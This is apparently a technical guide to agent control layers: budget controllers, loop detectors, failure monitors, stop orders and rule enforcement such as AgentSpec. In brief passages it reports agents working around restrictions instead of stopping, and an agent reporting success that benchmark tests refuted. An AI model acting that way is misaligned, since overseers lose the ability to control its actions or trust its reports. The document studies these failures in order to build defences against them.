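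The score is a practical form of the value of a computation, except that it divides by the resources an action uses instead of subtracting them. That makes sense when the budget is fixed and the aim is to get the most from each unit, but it also favours actions that use few resources. Guards, fixed rules applied after the scoring, correct for this by blocking answers with weak support, requiring a minimum number of searches for questions that combine facts, and discouraging the agent from splitting up simple questions.

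Suppose an agent has three calls and 500 tokens (invented numbers) to answer the earlier question about the birthplace of a film's director. Its first search finds the director's name, leaving two calls and 350 tokens.

| Action | Progress | Structure | Penalty | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Decompose | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.32 |
| Answer | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.4 | 0.38 |

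The agent has no evidence about the birthplace, and answering scores highest only because it uses few resources. A guard blocks that action, so the controller picks the next best one, which is to decompose the question. The controller then tells the model to look up where the director was born and not to search for the whole question again.

Suppose the search finds the birthplace and leaves one call and 200 tokens. Another search might confirm the fact, which would add 0.10 for progress, but the penalty has risen to 0.20. The total is negative, so searching again scores 0. Answering is now well supported and scores 1.25, so the run ends with one call unused.

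### How well the controller worked

Fang and colleagues tested the controller with Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-122B and GPT-5.4 mini on the four question sets that Li and colleagues used. The limits ranged from one tool call and 100 output tokens to three calls and 500 tokens, and a run that exceeded either limit counted as a failure. Their main measure, F1, is the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1.

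With Qwen3-32B, the controller had the best F1 in seven of the 16 combinations of question set and limit, and tied for the best in two more. Averaging the four question sets shows where it helped:

| Calls and tokens | BATS | Tree search alone | With the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 100 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 2 and 200 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 300 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 3 and 500 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

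The controller's large average lead over BATS comes entirely from the two smallest budgets. BATS prompts the model for a plan and a detailed check, which hardly fit in 100 or 200 tokens. At the two larger budgets, the two systems perform about equally well, although the controller used roughly 30 percent fewer tokens in the runs that stayed within the limits.

With Qwen3.5-122B, the controller still led at smaller budgets, but BATS or the tree search alone led in several combinations, mostly at larger budgets. Averaged over all three models, the controller's F1 was 0.12 higher than BATS's and 0.05 higher than the tree search's.

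Fang and colleagues also removed each of the controller's four parts in turn, using Qwen3-32B with two calls and 300 tokens. Average F1 was 0.52 for the full controller and 0.41 for the tree search alone. It fell to 0.38 without the budget penalty and to between 0.40 and 0.41 when any one of the other three parts was removed, so each removal eliminated the whole gain. The parts may depend on each other that strongly, but that would be unusual, so the test is worth repeating before copying the design.

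The size of the gain is also uncertain. The paper reports the controller's improvement over the tree search in three places, and the percentages differ:

| Question set | Test of removed parts | Chart of the two stages | Main results, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 15% | 5.7% | 15% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 40% | 11.8% | 38% |
| MuSiQue | 26% | 14.7% | 18% |
| Bamboogle | 33% | 18.4% | 26% |

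The appendices describe the ablation method and give the full main results, but they do not explain the difference. The controller does better in all three versions, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Part of the improvement comes from rewording answers rather than from better searching. After the search, a second stage may replace the answer with a slightly different wording that the evidence supports. In one example it changes "3,677" to "3,677 seated", and in another it adds a military decoration to a writer's name. Such changes can raise F1 by bringing the answer closer to the reference text, but they hardly matter to a user. According to the chart of the two stages, the second stage accounts for 42 percent of the gain on MuSiQue, 28 percent on Bamboogle, 13 percent on 2WikiMultihopQA and none on HotpotQA.

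The controller also cut the average time per question from 20.9 to 15.2 seconds, because taking fewer useless steps saved more time than the scoring took.

### When each tool has its own price

Counting calls is enough if every search costs about the same, but a financial agent may have to choose between a free web search, a cheap database of company filings and an expensive data feed. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a system called INTENT.

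When the agent proposes a call, INTENT simulates the rest of the agent's plan, using a model trained on past tool calls to imitate the tools. It assumes at first that every call works. It then estimates the chance p that each call will really give the agent what it wants, and divides the call's price by p. If an agent repeats a call until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance, it needs 1/p attempts on average. The system allows the call if

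$$\gamma \sum_k \frac{\text{price}_k}{p_k} \le \text{remaining budget}$$

where γ sets how cautious the system is. The next call must also be affordable by itself, so spending never exceeds the budget.

Suppose an agent has 45 credits left. It plans a web search that costs 8 credits and works 40 percent of the time, then a database query that costs 15 and works half the time. The listed prices total 23 credits, but the expected cost is 8/0.4 + 15/0.5 = 50. With γ set to 1, INTENT blocks the search and shows the agent the plan with its estimated chances. The agent could then choose a data feed that costs 35 credits and works 90 percent of the time, for an expected cost of about 39. That plan can still fail, because after one unsuccessful call the agent couldn't afford another.

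Liu, Tian and colleagues tested the system on 765 tasks. Each task had a budget of 50 credits and about 20 tools, which cost between 5 and 50 credits each.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | Solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| BATS, with a hard limit | 100% | 53.0% | 100% | 52.8% |
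| INTENT | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

GPT-4.1 mini overspent in 32.8 percent of tasks even when the prompt included the prices and its spending. A notice can improve an agent's choices, but it can't replace a hard limit. A simpler method, which abandons any path that would exceed the budget and tries another, solved 44.9 percent of the tasks with GPT-4.1 mini. With GPT-5 nano, it solved 57.2 percent and did better than BATS.

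Because of its simulations, INTENT used about three times as many tokens as the agent that had the prices in its prompt. This makes sense when a tool call costs dollars rather than a cent.

The test may also make it look too easy to save money on tools. Liu, Tian and colleagues assigned the prices at random, so an expensive tool was no better on average than a cheap one. In a real market, a more expensive data source is often more accurate or complete, and an agent that avoids it may get a worse answer. A builder should include some tasks that only the expensive tool can solve before trusting such a system.

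### From three searches to a long research run

Fang and colleagues' runs had at most three calls and Li and colleagues' at most 20, but a long research run may make hundreds. The method that performs best with a small budget can do worse than others when the budget is large.

*Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) compares an agent that can only write search queries with one that also controls how the program processes the candidate documents. Both received a budget notice and ran on 128 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a variant of BrowseComp. With a limit of 10 decisions, the agent that only wrote queries got 39.1 percent right and the other got 35.2 percent. With 30 to 50 decisions, the agent with more control led by about 12 to 13 percentage points. The difference at 10 decisions is only five questions and may be due to chance, but a builder who tested only at that limit would have had no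 reason to choose the agent that does better on long runs.

The signals for repeated searches and lack of progress in Fang and colleagues' controller could hardly matter in their test, because they need several searches to build up and the test involved only three calls. In a run of 200 calls, they may be the most important signals.

By contrast, the budget penalty weakens as the call limit rises. One search uses a third of a three-call budget, so the penalty rises quickly, but ten useless searches use only a tenth of a 100-call budget and add almost no penalty. The recommendations in the budget notice and the exponent in the tree search also depend on the share of the budget left, so a high limit weakens them too. A long run also needs a test based on results, such as whether the last few searches found any fact not already in the record.

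Each search also costs more as the record grows, though the increase is small in a run of three calls. Liu and colleagues limited this increase by keeping only the latest tool result. In BATS, this lowered the cost per question from $1.20 to $1.10 without reducing accuracy. BrowseComp requires only a short answer, however, and an agent that writes a long report may need to reread its sources.

Budget notices have the best evidence for longer runs, because Liu and colleagues tested them with up to 100 calls, and on coding and customer service as well as search. The evidence is weakest for the controller's exact weights, which Fang and colleagues kept the same in every test but never used in a run of more than three calls.

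### Why more budget did not always help

When a higher call limit doesn't help, the most common reason is that the agent didn't use the extra calls. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50 to 100 calls per tool, fewer than 1 percent of runs had reached the old limit, so the increase could make little difference. In the coding test, where runs used nearly all of their calls, raising the limit from 50 to 70 increased the share of solved problems from 36.8 to 63.0 percent without any notice to the agent.

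An agent given a larger budget may also just repeat itself. When Li and colleagues gave the voting method four times as many calls with Qwen3-30B, a model that doesn't write out long reasoning, the method's score rose only from 28.9 to 29.3 percent. They attribute this to the model making the same mistake in every attempt. The tree search scored 38.6 percent with the smallest budget because it pushed the model to try something different after an unhelpful step. But its results also levelled off at larger budgets. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability to combine many documents, though they didn't test that explanation separately.

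Fang and colleagues write that extra budget can do harm by leading to redundant searches or a worse final answer. Their evidence is mixed. In a separate test on Bamboogle, F1 fell from 0.60 with two calls and 300 tokens to 0.56 with three calls and 500 tokens. But in the main results for Qwen3-32B, the controller's F1 rose with every increase in budget on all four question sets, including Bamboogle.

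Sometimes the search engine limits accuracy. In *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, McCleary and Ghawaly (2026) tested six models on three question sets, using a program that shows the remaining budget and blocks calls beyond it. More searches improved accuracy only up to a small number. Among the changes they compared, the largest average gain came from combining keyword matching with matching by meaning, then putting the most relevant results first. Letting the model write more helped most with questions that require combining facts from several documents.

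Before raising a search limit, a builder should look at how past runs ended. If few runs reached the limit and many answers were wrong, a budget notice or a check on the answer is likely to help more than extra searches. If many runs were still finding new facts when they reached the limit, a higher one is worth testing. If the searches kept returning the same pages, it is better to improve the search tool than to raise the limit.

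## Deciding when to stop

A control layer may have to end a run for any of six reasons. Each reason needs its own test and affects what should happen next. For example, a stuck run may need a different model, while a run that reached its spending limit may only need more money.

| Reason to stop | Test |
|---|---|
| The task is done | Code checks the result, for example by running the tests or counting the summaries |
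| Enough is known | The record contains every fact that the answer depends on |
| The run is repeating itself | The same call has returned the same result several times |
| Success has become unlikely | Continuing would cost more than it is worth on average |
| A limit or rule prevents further work | No useful step fits the budget, or the rules forbid all that remain |
| A person orders a stop | The layer finds a stop order before the next step |

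The control layer should first check for a stop order, because an order applies whatever state the run is in. It should then check whether the task is complete, before checking any limits.

### Finishing the task

A run normally ends when the model sends a message with no tool call. This is an unreliable sign of completion, because a model may write that it will now run the tests and then fail to request the call. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) can instead signal completion by calling a tool, with a summary and a status of success or failure. This call gives the control layer a definite point at which to check the result.

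The status is only the model's judgment. In one coding run that Liang and colleagues examined, the agent reported that its local tests passed and that it was ready to finish, but its fix failed the benchmark's tests. The control layer should run its own check when one is available and otherwise label the result unchecked.

### Knowing enough

For routine tasks, a builder can list the facts a decision needs. To decide whether a customer can return a jacket, an agent might need the purchase date, the returns policy and the jacket's condition. Once all three are in the record, code can end the search. Nobody can write such a list for an open-ended question, so a model has to judge whether the evidence is enough.

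In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to decide when to stop. For medical diagnosis, they used simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, and after each answer measured how often another model would reach the right diagnosis. They looked for conversations in which a single answer raised that rate by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled them "terminate". They then replaced only the last question and answer, so that the rate fell below 30 percent, and labelled the new version "continue". GPT-4o wrote a reason for each label.

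The two versions are almost the same length, so a model can't tell them apart by counting questions. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. The untrained model rarely stopped. On 200 dermatology cases unlike those used in training, both of these models did worse than a rule that stops after a fixed number of questions. The model trained on pairs did better than that rule, though by a smaller margin than on cases like those in its training.

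The pairs seem to matter more than the written reasons. In a test of whether a model could tell when a conversation contained enough information, the untrained model was right 57 percent of the time. Training on pairs alone raised this to 85 percent, while training on pairs with reasons raised it to only 66 percent. Liu, Qu and colleagues argue that the reasons still help a model handle new cases, but their evidence is a test on about 30 conversations.

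A builder could make similar pairs from past runs with known answers by removing the one fact that settled each case. The method hasn't been tested on a long research run, where having enough evidence may depend on dozens of documents.

### Detecting repeated calls

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, define a loop precisely. A step is a repeat if the agent has already made the same tool call, with the same arguments, and received the same result. Write x_t for the call and result at step t, ignoring differences in the call's formatting. Step t is then a repeat if

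$$x_t = x_i \quad \text{for some } i < t$$

The definition includes the result because repeating a call can be useful. An agent that reruns a test after an edit makes the same call, but the test may now pass. The detector in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* compares only the tool and its arguments, over the last 20 calls. It can therefore act before a call runs, but it may flag a useful rerun.

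OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, flags a run when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. That test misses an agent that alternates between two useless calls. A window of recent steps catches both patterns:

```text
after each tool call:
    signature = (tool, arguments, result), without formatting or timestamps
    repeats = number of the previous 20 steps with the same signature
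    if repeats >= 3:
        end the run as "repeating"
    else if repeats >= 1:
        add a warning to the result before the model reads it
```

The layer has to compute the signature before it adds the warning, since otherwise the warning makes the second result look new. It should also exempt tools that wait for something, because a build server may correctly return "still running" ten times.

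Exact matching misses an agent that rewords the same failed search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests also comparing the meaning of consecutive actions, or measuring progress on the task and intervening after several steps without progress. Comparing meaning is riskier because useful consecutive actions can also be similar, such as reading page 6 of a document and then page 7. Counting new facts, passed tests or finished items is safer when the task has something to count.

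A warning often gets a model out of a loop. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetic sequencing software with open models, a message telling the model to summarize its work ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. The other two continued until they reached the cap on calls. If a warning fails, the control layer can block the repeated action for one step, return to a state saved before the loop began, or give the user the partial results and ask for guidance.

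Blocking repeated calls had little effect in a test by Chen and colleagues. Their blocker refused a repeated call and returned the earlier result. With the blocker, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, proposed a call it had already made in 71.3 percent of tasks, compared with 69.8 percent without it. The model solved 25.3 percent of tasks with the blocker, compared with 25.1 percent without it, and took almost as many steps.

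Training saved many more steps. Chen and colleagues used each looping action as a bad example and the agent's next different, non-looping action as a good one. The share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3 to 6.1 percent, and the average run fell from 15.0 to 4.7 steps. But the model solved only 25.9 percent of tasks, so the loops had mostly wasted steps on runs that would have failed anyway. The same training raised the share of tasks solved by the larger Qwen3-32B from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, which suggests that loops prevent some successes.

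A single repeat is not enough reason to end a run. On average across six models, 59.5 percent of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4 percent of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48 and 12 percent, so about half of its looping runs still succeeded.

Programs that shorten an agent's record can cause loops. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of runs with its full history, and in 57.3 percent when a program replaced older steps with summaries. When Chen and colleagues deleted the latest completed call from 300 records, the agent's chance of immediately repeating it rose from 3.3 to 48.8 percent. This is a good reason to keep recent calls word for word, though it won't prevent every loop, since summaries that listed every past call still led to loops in more than half of runs.

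A cap on steps can stop an agent when other checks fail, but only if it covers the code that repeats. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 agent projects for loops that no effective limit covers, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In one project, a function that wraps the model keeps calling it for as long as the model requests web searches. A cap on requests to the provider would stop this loop, but a cap on the agent's turns wouldn't, because all of the calls happen within a single turn.

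### Asking the model whether it can still succeed

A run can also be hopeless without repeating anything. A layer that tries to stop such runs early can make two kinds of mistake. A false abort stops a run that would have succeeded, and a false continue allows a run that will fail to go on.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether models can tell when their own runs will fail. They recorded complete runs, then showed the same model each run up to a given turn, with the amount it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model had to answer with a range or the word "impossible". The researchers could then compare every forecast with what happened in the recorded run.

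The tests covered five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban), questions that need searches (Search-R1), software problems (SWE-bench) and a simulated warehouse business. In all 20 combinations of model and task, forecasts were too low more often than too high. Warnings of failure also came late. In failed runs, the models still predicted that success was possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

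Acting on the warnings was still useful. Stopping each run at its first "impossible" would have saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The results differed greatly between tasks:

| Task | Tokens saved in failed runs, by model | False "impossible" verdicts, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 545 of 6,399 |
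| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0 of 2,560 |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 15 of 2,843 |
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 2 of 1,677 |

About 97 percent of the false verdicts came from the warehouse, where the researchers set the goals so that half the runs could not reach them. Lin and colleagues describe the totals as forecasts from successful runs, but the warehouse total matches the number of forecasts from all runs, so the true error rate there may be about 17 percent, twice what the table implies.

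The software results are the most encouraging for coding agents because the verdicts would have stopped 44 of 125 failed runs and no successful ones. But the researchers sampled only about eight turns from each run, so a layer that asked for a verdict at every turn would have more chances to make a mistake. They also didn't count the compute each verdict takes, which grows with the length of the record the model has to read.

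Fine-tuning raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether a Sokoban run could still succeed from 25.5 to about 90 percent. However, forecasting skill transferred poorly between tasks, so a builder would need training examples from each type of task. Search-R1 runs with most models lasted only two to four turns, so stopping them early would save little even with accurate forecasts.

### Several checks in one run

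A layer that checks a run repeatedly can stop it at any check, so a good run has to pass all of them. If five checks each keep 95 percent of good runs, and their mistakes are independent, the share that survives all five is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

If five independent checks each wrongly stop 5 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, together they stop about 23 of every 100 such runs. Real checks are rarely independent, though. The five would stop only 5 of every 100 if they all made mistakes on the same runs, and 25 if each made mistakes on different runs. Each check's error rate therefore isn't enough to predict how many good runs the layer will lose.

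Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, solve this by setting one recall target for the whole run. After each of an agent's first six rounds, a simple statistical model called a probe estimates the chance of failure from the language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating text. A gate ends the run if the estimate is above that round's threshold. Recall is the share of eventually successful runs that pass every gate.

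When five gates must together reach 95 percent recall, it is better to allow more mistakes at the gates that predict failure well than to let each gate stop about 1 percent of good runs. In one of the tests, the probe ranked a failing run above a successful one 59 percent of the time after the first round and 90 percent after the third. It is therefore better to stop no runs at the first gate and let the third stop more of the good ones.

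Ruan and colleagues find the best division by trying 46,656 combinations of strictness on recorded runs. They discard every combination that keeps too few successes overall, with a margin of two percentage points for safety, and choose the one that saves the most computation. The strongest results in two text environments, a crafting game (TextCraft) and a simulated online shop (WebShop), were:

| Agent and recall target | Best single gate | Equal strictness at all gates | Joint target |
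|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B, 90% | 40.1% saved | 8.3% saved | 60.2% saved |
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B, 95% | 25.8% | 0% | 45.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, 90% | 8.3% | 0% | 54.9% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, 95% | 3.8% | 0% | 41.5% |

The other four combinations of model and environment saved between 25 and 47 percent of all generated tokens at 90 percent recall.

Most builders can't copy this system directly, because providers of closed models don't give customers access to the models' activations. The same method with only outside signals, such as error messages and output length, saved much less. At 95 percent recall, it saved 9.9 percent in the WebShop test with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 41.6 percent for the probe. The tests used only small models, so they don't show how early one could predict a frontier agent's failures.

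The joint target is useful with any kind of check, as is the paper's calculation of how many runs a builder needs. To show with 95 percent confidence that a policy keeps at least a share ρ of good runs, the builder has to test it on at least n new runs that succeed, where

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln \rho}$$

Supporting a claim that a stopping policy preserves at least 95 percent of successful runs requires testing it on at least 59 of them, even if it doesn't stop any. A 99 percent target requires 299. A team with only 60 recorded successes therefore can't support a claim that its stopping rule loses fewer than 1 percent.

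### A cheap monitor that reads only text

Liang and colleagues built a monitor that doesn't need activations. They labelled parts of finished coding runs with each run's final outcome, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on them. The monitor reads the agent's three latest actions and their results at step 5 and every third step after that. Five copies each estimate the chance of failure, and the run ends if their average estimate passes a threshold.

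Liang and colleagues took the highest score that each successful practice run reached at any check, then set the threshold so that no more than 5 percent of these maximums would cross it. This method sets one target for the whole run and is much simpler than searching thousands of combinations.

| Benchmark and agent | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Change in cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
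| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same threshold stopped 1.0 percent of good runs on one benchmark and 27.8 percent on the other. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs may be part of the cause, because they involve more checks. Builders should therefore recalibrate the threshold for each new type of task.

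Deciding when to stop an agent can be hard. In one false abort, the monitor estimated a 0.955 chance of failure at step 20, when the agent was repeatedly trying to recover its terminal, but the recorded run went on to solve the problem. A loop detector might also have stopped this run.

The monitor's main advantage is its price of about 0.024 cents per check. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly better at ranking the same runs, but on SWE-bench Verified its checks cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 it cost to complete the 425 runs it was monitoring, so stopping runs early could not have saved enough to cover the checks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, where runs cost more, all three judge models lowered the cost per solved problem.

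### When early stopping pays

Suppose 100 runs cost $2 each and 60 succeed. Each success costs $200/60, or $3.33. Now suppose a stopping rule saves $40, mostly on failed runs, but also stops three runs that would have succeeded. The remaining 57 successes cost $160, or $2.81 each.

The rule lowers the cost per success but can still reduce the net gain. If a success is worth $20, the original runs produce $1,200 of value for $200, a net gain of $1,000. With the rule, they produce $1,140 for $160, a net gain of $980.

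Let S be the execution cost that the rule saves, M the cost of monitoring, F the number of false aborts and v the value of a success. The rule is worthwhile if

$$S - M > Fv$$

With free monitoring, the rule in the example is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than $13.33. Liang and colleagues use a different condition, which asks only whether the cost per success falls. Let g be the share of execution cost saved, m the monitoring cost as a share of the original execution cost, and r the share of successes lost. The cost per success falls if

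$$g > m + r$$

The example passes easily because it saves 20 percent of the cost and loses 5 percent of the successes. So does the monitor with GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Pro, although it reduced solved problems from 144 to 104. If an engineer has to fix the 40 lost problems by hand, the policy is probably bad.

Cost per success is the right measure when a team has more tasks than it can afford to attempt. At $2.81 per success, $200 buys about 71 successes instead of 60. The measure suits a company generating training examples, but not one handling customers' refund requests, because every request needs an answer. The refund company could recover some of the lost successes by retrying stopped runs, but it would have to count the cost of the retries.

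The same comparison gives a threshold for a single run. If p is the chance that the run will succeed and c is the cost of continuing to the end, the layer should stop when

$$pv < c$$

If finishing a run would cost $1 and a success is worth $20, the layer should stop only when the chance of success is below 5 percent. The threshold rises to 50 percent if a success is worth $2. Few monitors can reliably identify runs with a chance below 5 percent, so early stopping suits large numbers of low-value tasks better than valuable ones. When a monitor flags a valuable task, the layer can call in a stronger model or a person instead of ending the run.

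### Stop orders from outside

A person may need to stop a run that passes every test. The simplest way is to set a flag that the layer checks before each step. This fails if the program hangs or someone has disabled the layer, so an outside system must also be able to cut off the agent's access to its model and tools.

In November 2026, OpenAI described *Control Room*, a system for its research infrastructure that tracks model workloads from one place and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. It also halts output if the system itself goes down, so that models don't keep running without a working stop control.

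The research agent in the spending-cap demonstration described earlier ran ten searches in about 14 seconds. At that rate, it could run 25 more in the 35 seconds before the halt. A central stop therefore can't replace checking a dangerous action before it happens. A stop order should also shut down any servers that the agent has rented.

### What a stopped run should leave

A stopped run should return something that nobody can mistake for a finished result. If the eight-page report from an earlier example stops after five pages, the layer could return this:

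```text
status:      stopped before completion
reason:      repeating (page 6 returned the same error 4 times)
finished:    summaries of pages 1 to 5
missing:     pages 6, 7 and 8, and the report
uncertain:   none
resume from: saved state after page 5
spent:       $0.84 of $2.00
```

Code should write this statement from the layer's record, because the run may have no money left for another model call, and a model that has just failed may describe its work too favourably. If a readable summary matters, the layer can set aside enough money at the start for one final call.

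The saved state has to include the agent's record, any files it changed, the layer's counters and a list of completed actions. If the counters are missing, the resumed run gets a fresh budget. Whoever resumes the run should also change whatever caused the stop. A looping run, for example, will probably loop again if it restarts with the same record and model, so it should restart from before the loop, with a note about what failed.

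The most serious problems come from stopping an agent partway through an action. Suppose an agent issues a refund by sending the money and then marking the order as refunded. If the layer stops it between the two steps, the order won't be marked as refunded, and a resumed run may send the money again. Builders can prevent this by putting both steps in one tool and letting the layer stop the run only before or after the tool call. For changes to files, the agent can work on a copy that replaces the original only when the work is complete.

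An emergency stop or a crash may not allow time to finish, so the layer should record each action before it starts and again when it ends. An action with a recorded start but no recorded end goes under "uncertain" in the statement, and the resumed run must find out what happened before it tries the action again. Giving every payment its own identifier also helps, because a payment service that recognises the identifier can reject a duplicate. Returning to a saved state restores only what the layer saved, so it can't reverse a payment or unsend an email.

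## Checking actions against rules

To block forbidden steps before they run, a control layer needs rules precise enough for a program to check.

### Kinds of rule

| Kind | Example for a refund agent | What the layer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may read orders but not delete them | The name of the tool |
| Condition on arguments | A refund goes to the original payment method | The tool's inputs and the order's details |
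| Count | Each order gets at most one refund | A counter for each order |
| Order | The agent verifies the customer's identity before a refund | What has already happened |
| Follow-up | After a refund, the agent sends a receipt | What the agent still has to do |
| Approval | A member of staff approves each refund | A decision from outside the run |

The layer should get these facts from a reliable source. For example, it should look up the original payment method in the shop's database, because the agent may have misread it or copied a false claim from the customer.

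Putting the rules in an agent's prompt doesn't ensure that it follows them. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested agents on simulated help desks for a shop and an airline. With the company's policy in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed every rule in 93 percent of the shop's tasks and 70 percent of the airline's. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account, and the model tried to send it there although the policy forbade this.

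Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that agents have also sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping, so rules should be kept where the agent can't change them.

### An order rule as a state machine

A layer can enforce an order rule with a state machine, which is a list of states and the events that move a case from one to another. Suppose a shop lets its agent issue refunds, but only after the agent verifies the customer's identity and staff approve the amount. The layer keeps one machine for each order:

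| State | Identity check succeeds | Staff approve an amount | Agent requests a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Move to Verified | No change | Refuse |
| Verified | No change | Move to Approved | Refuse |
| Approved | No change | Store the new amount | If the amount matches, move to Paying and run it |
| Paying | No change | No change | Refuse |
| Refunded | No change | No change | Refuse |

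When the payment service confirms the refund, the order moves from Paying to Refunded. If the service reports that no money moved, the order returns to Approved.

Suppose the agent requests an $80 refund immediately. The layer blocks the request and returns an instruction to verify the customer first. The agent then looks up a misspelled email address and gets an error. The order stays in Unverified because only a successful lookup counts as verification. The next lookup succeeds, and staff approve $80. The layer will now block a request for $95 but allow one for $80. A duplicate request sent at the same moment fails because the order is already in Paying. If the payment times out, the order stays there until someone finds out whether the money moved.

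Each order needs its own machine, rather than one machine for the whole run. Otherwise, a customer could verify their own identity and then get a refund on a stranger's order. Kamath and colleagues' rule for opening an order therefore requires that the identity lookup succeeded and that the order exists and belongs to the customer the agent found.

This restricts the agent less than a fixed sequence of steps would. The layer controls only the events that lead to a refund, so the agent can still search the returns policy or question the customer in any state.

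### AgentSpec

Rules also need to be readable, so that people who know the business can review them. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a small language for this, in which each rule has a trigger, conditions and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to act, a change in its surroundings or the end of its task. The conditions are functions that return true or false. If they all return true when the trigger occurs, the layer applies the enforcement.

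In this form, a rule for refunds to a different payment method could be:

```text
rule @inspect_refund
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    !is_original_payment_method
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The rule is easy to read, but its accuracy depends on the function `is_original_payment_method`, which a programmer has to write. One of Kamath and colleagues' own conditions is too broad. The shop's policy allows refunds to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the condition accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", so by itself it wouldn't stop a refund to a stranger's card.

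AgentSpec has four enforcements:

| Enforcement | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| `user_inspection` | A person decides whether the action runs | The run waits, and the person may approve without reading |
| `llm_self_examine` | The model learns which rule it broke and proposes another action | It costs a model call, and the model may make another mistake |
| `invoke_action` | The layer runs a preset action, such as an identity check | The preset action may not suit the case |
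| `stop` | The run ends | A false alarm loses the whole run |

On a help desk, the user is the customer who wants the money, so the layer has to send the inspection to staff instead.

Wang and colleagues tested the language in three domains. In the first, they gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79 percent. They report over 90 percent in the abstract, which matches the counts only if two categories are excluded because the agent's programs lacked the flaw the instructions asked for. When they reviewed the flagged programs, they judged about one in six harmless. The test included no ordinary programs, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

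The second domain was a simulated household robot. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in a category. With rules, it carried out none, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. One rule covered 96 of the 250 risky scenarios by stopping the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet. Such a list is safe but causes a false alarm whenever it omits a suitable target.

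In the third, self-driving software obeyed the traffic laws in all eight scenarios, using rules from the same earlier project that supplied the scenarios.

Evaluating the conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose runs averaged 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot. These times exclude any delay after a rule fires. In Kamath and colleagues' help-desk tests with Qwen3-32B, adding AgentSpec raised the average time per task from 333 to 409 seconds. Most of the increase probably came from the extra steps agents took after refusals.

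Wang and colleagues also had o1, an older OpenAI model, write the rules. These rules caught 87 percent of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, the paper gives two conflicting figures for the share of risky cases the rules caught, 95.56 percent and 70.96 percent. It also gives 95.56 percent as the rules' precision (the share of alarms that were correct). The lower figure is the safer one for a builder to assume.

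Some of the model's rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the system files named in its examples. Others were too broad. Given a vague instruction to prevent unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Clearer policies seem to help. The rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated from the shop's written policy for Kamath and colleagues' system worked as well as the researchers' own.

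### Revising rules from labelled runs

Even good rules become outdated when a team adds tools or changes models. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, start with expert-written AgentSpec rules and revise them using past runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The program repeats four steps:

1. It applies the current rules to the runs and collects false alarms and missed violations.
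2. It searches for the smallest combination of existing conditions that separates the two groups, a method called inductive logic programming.
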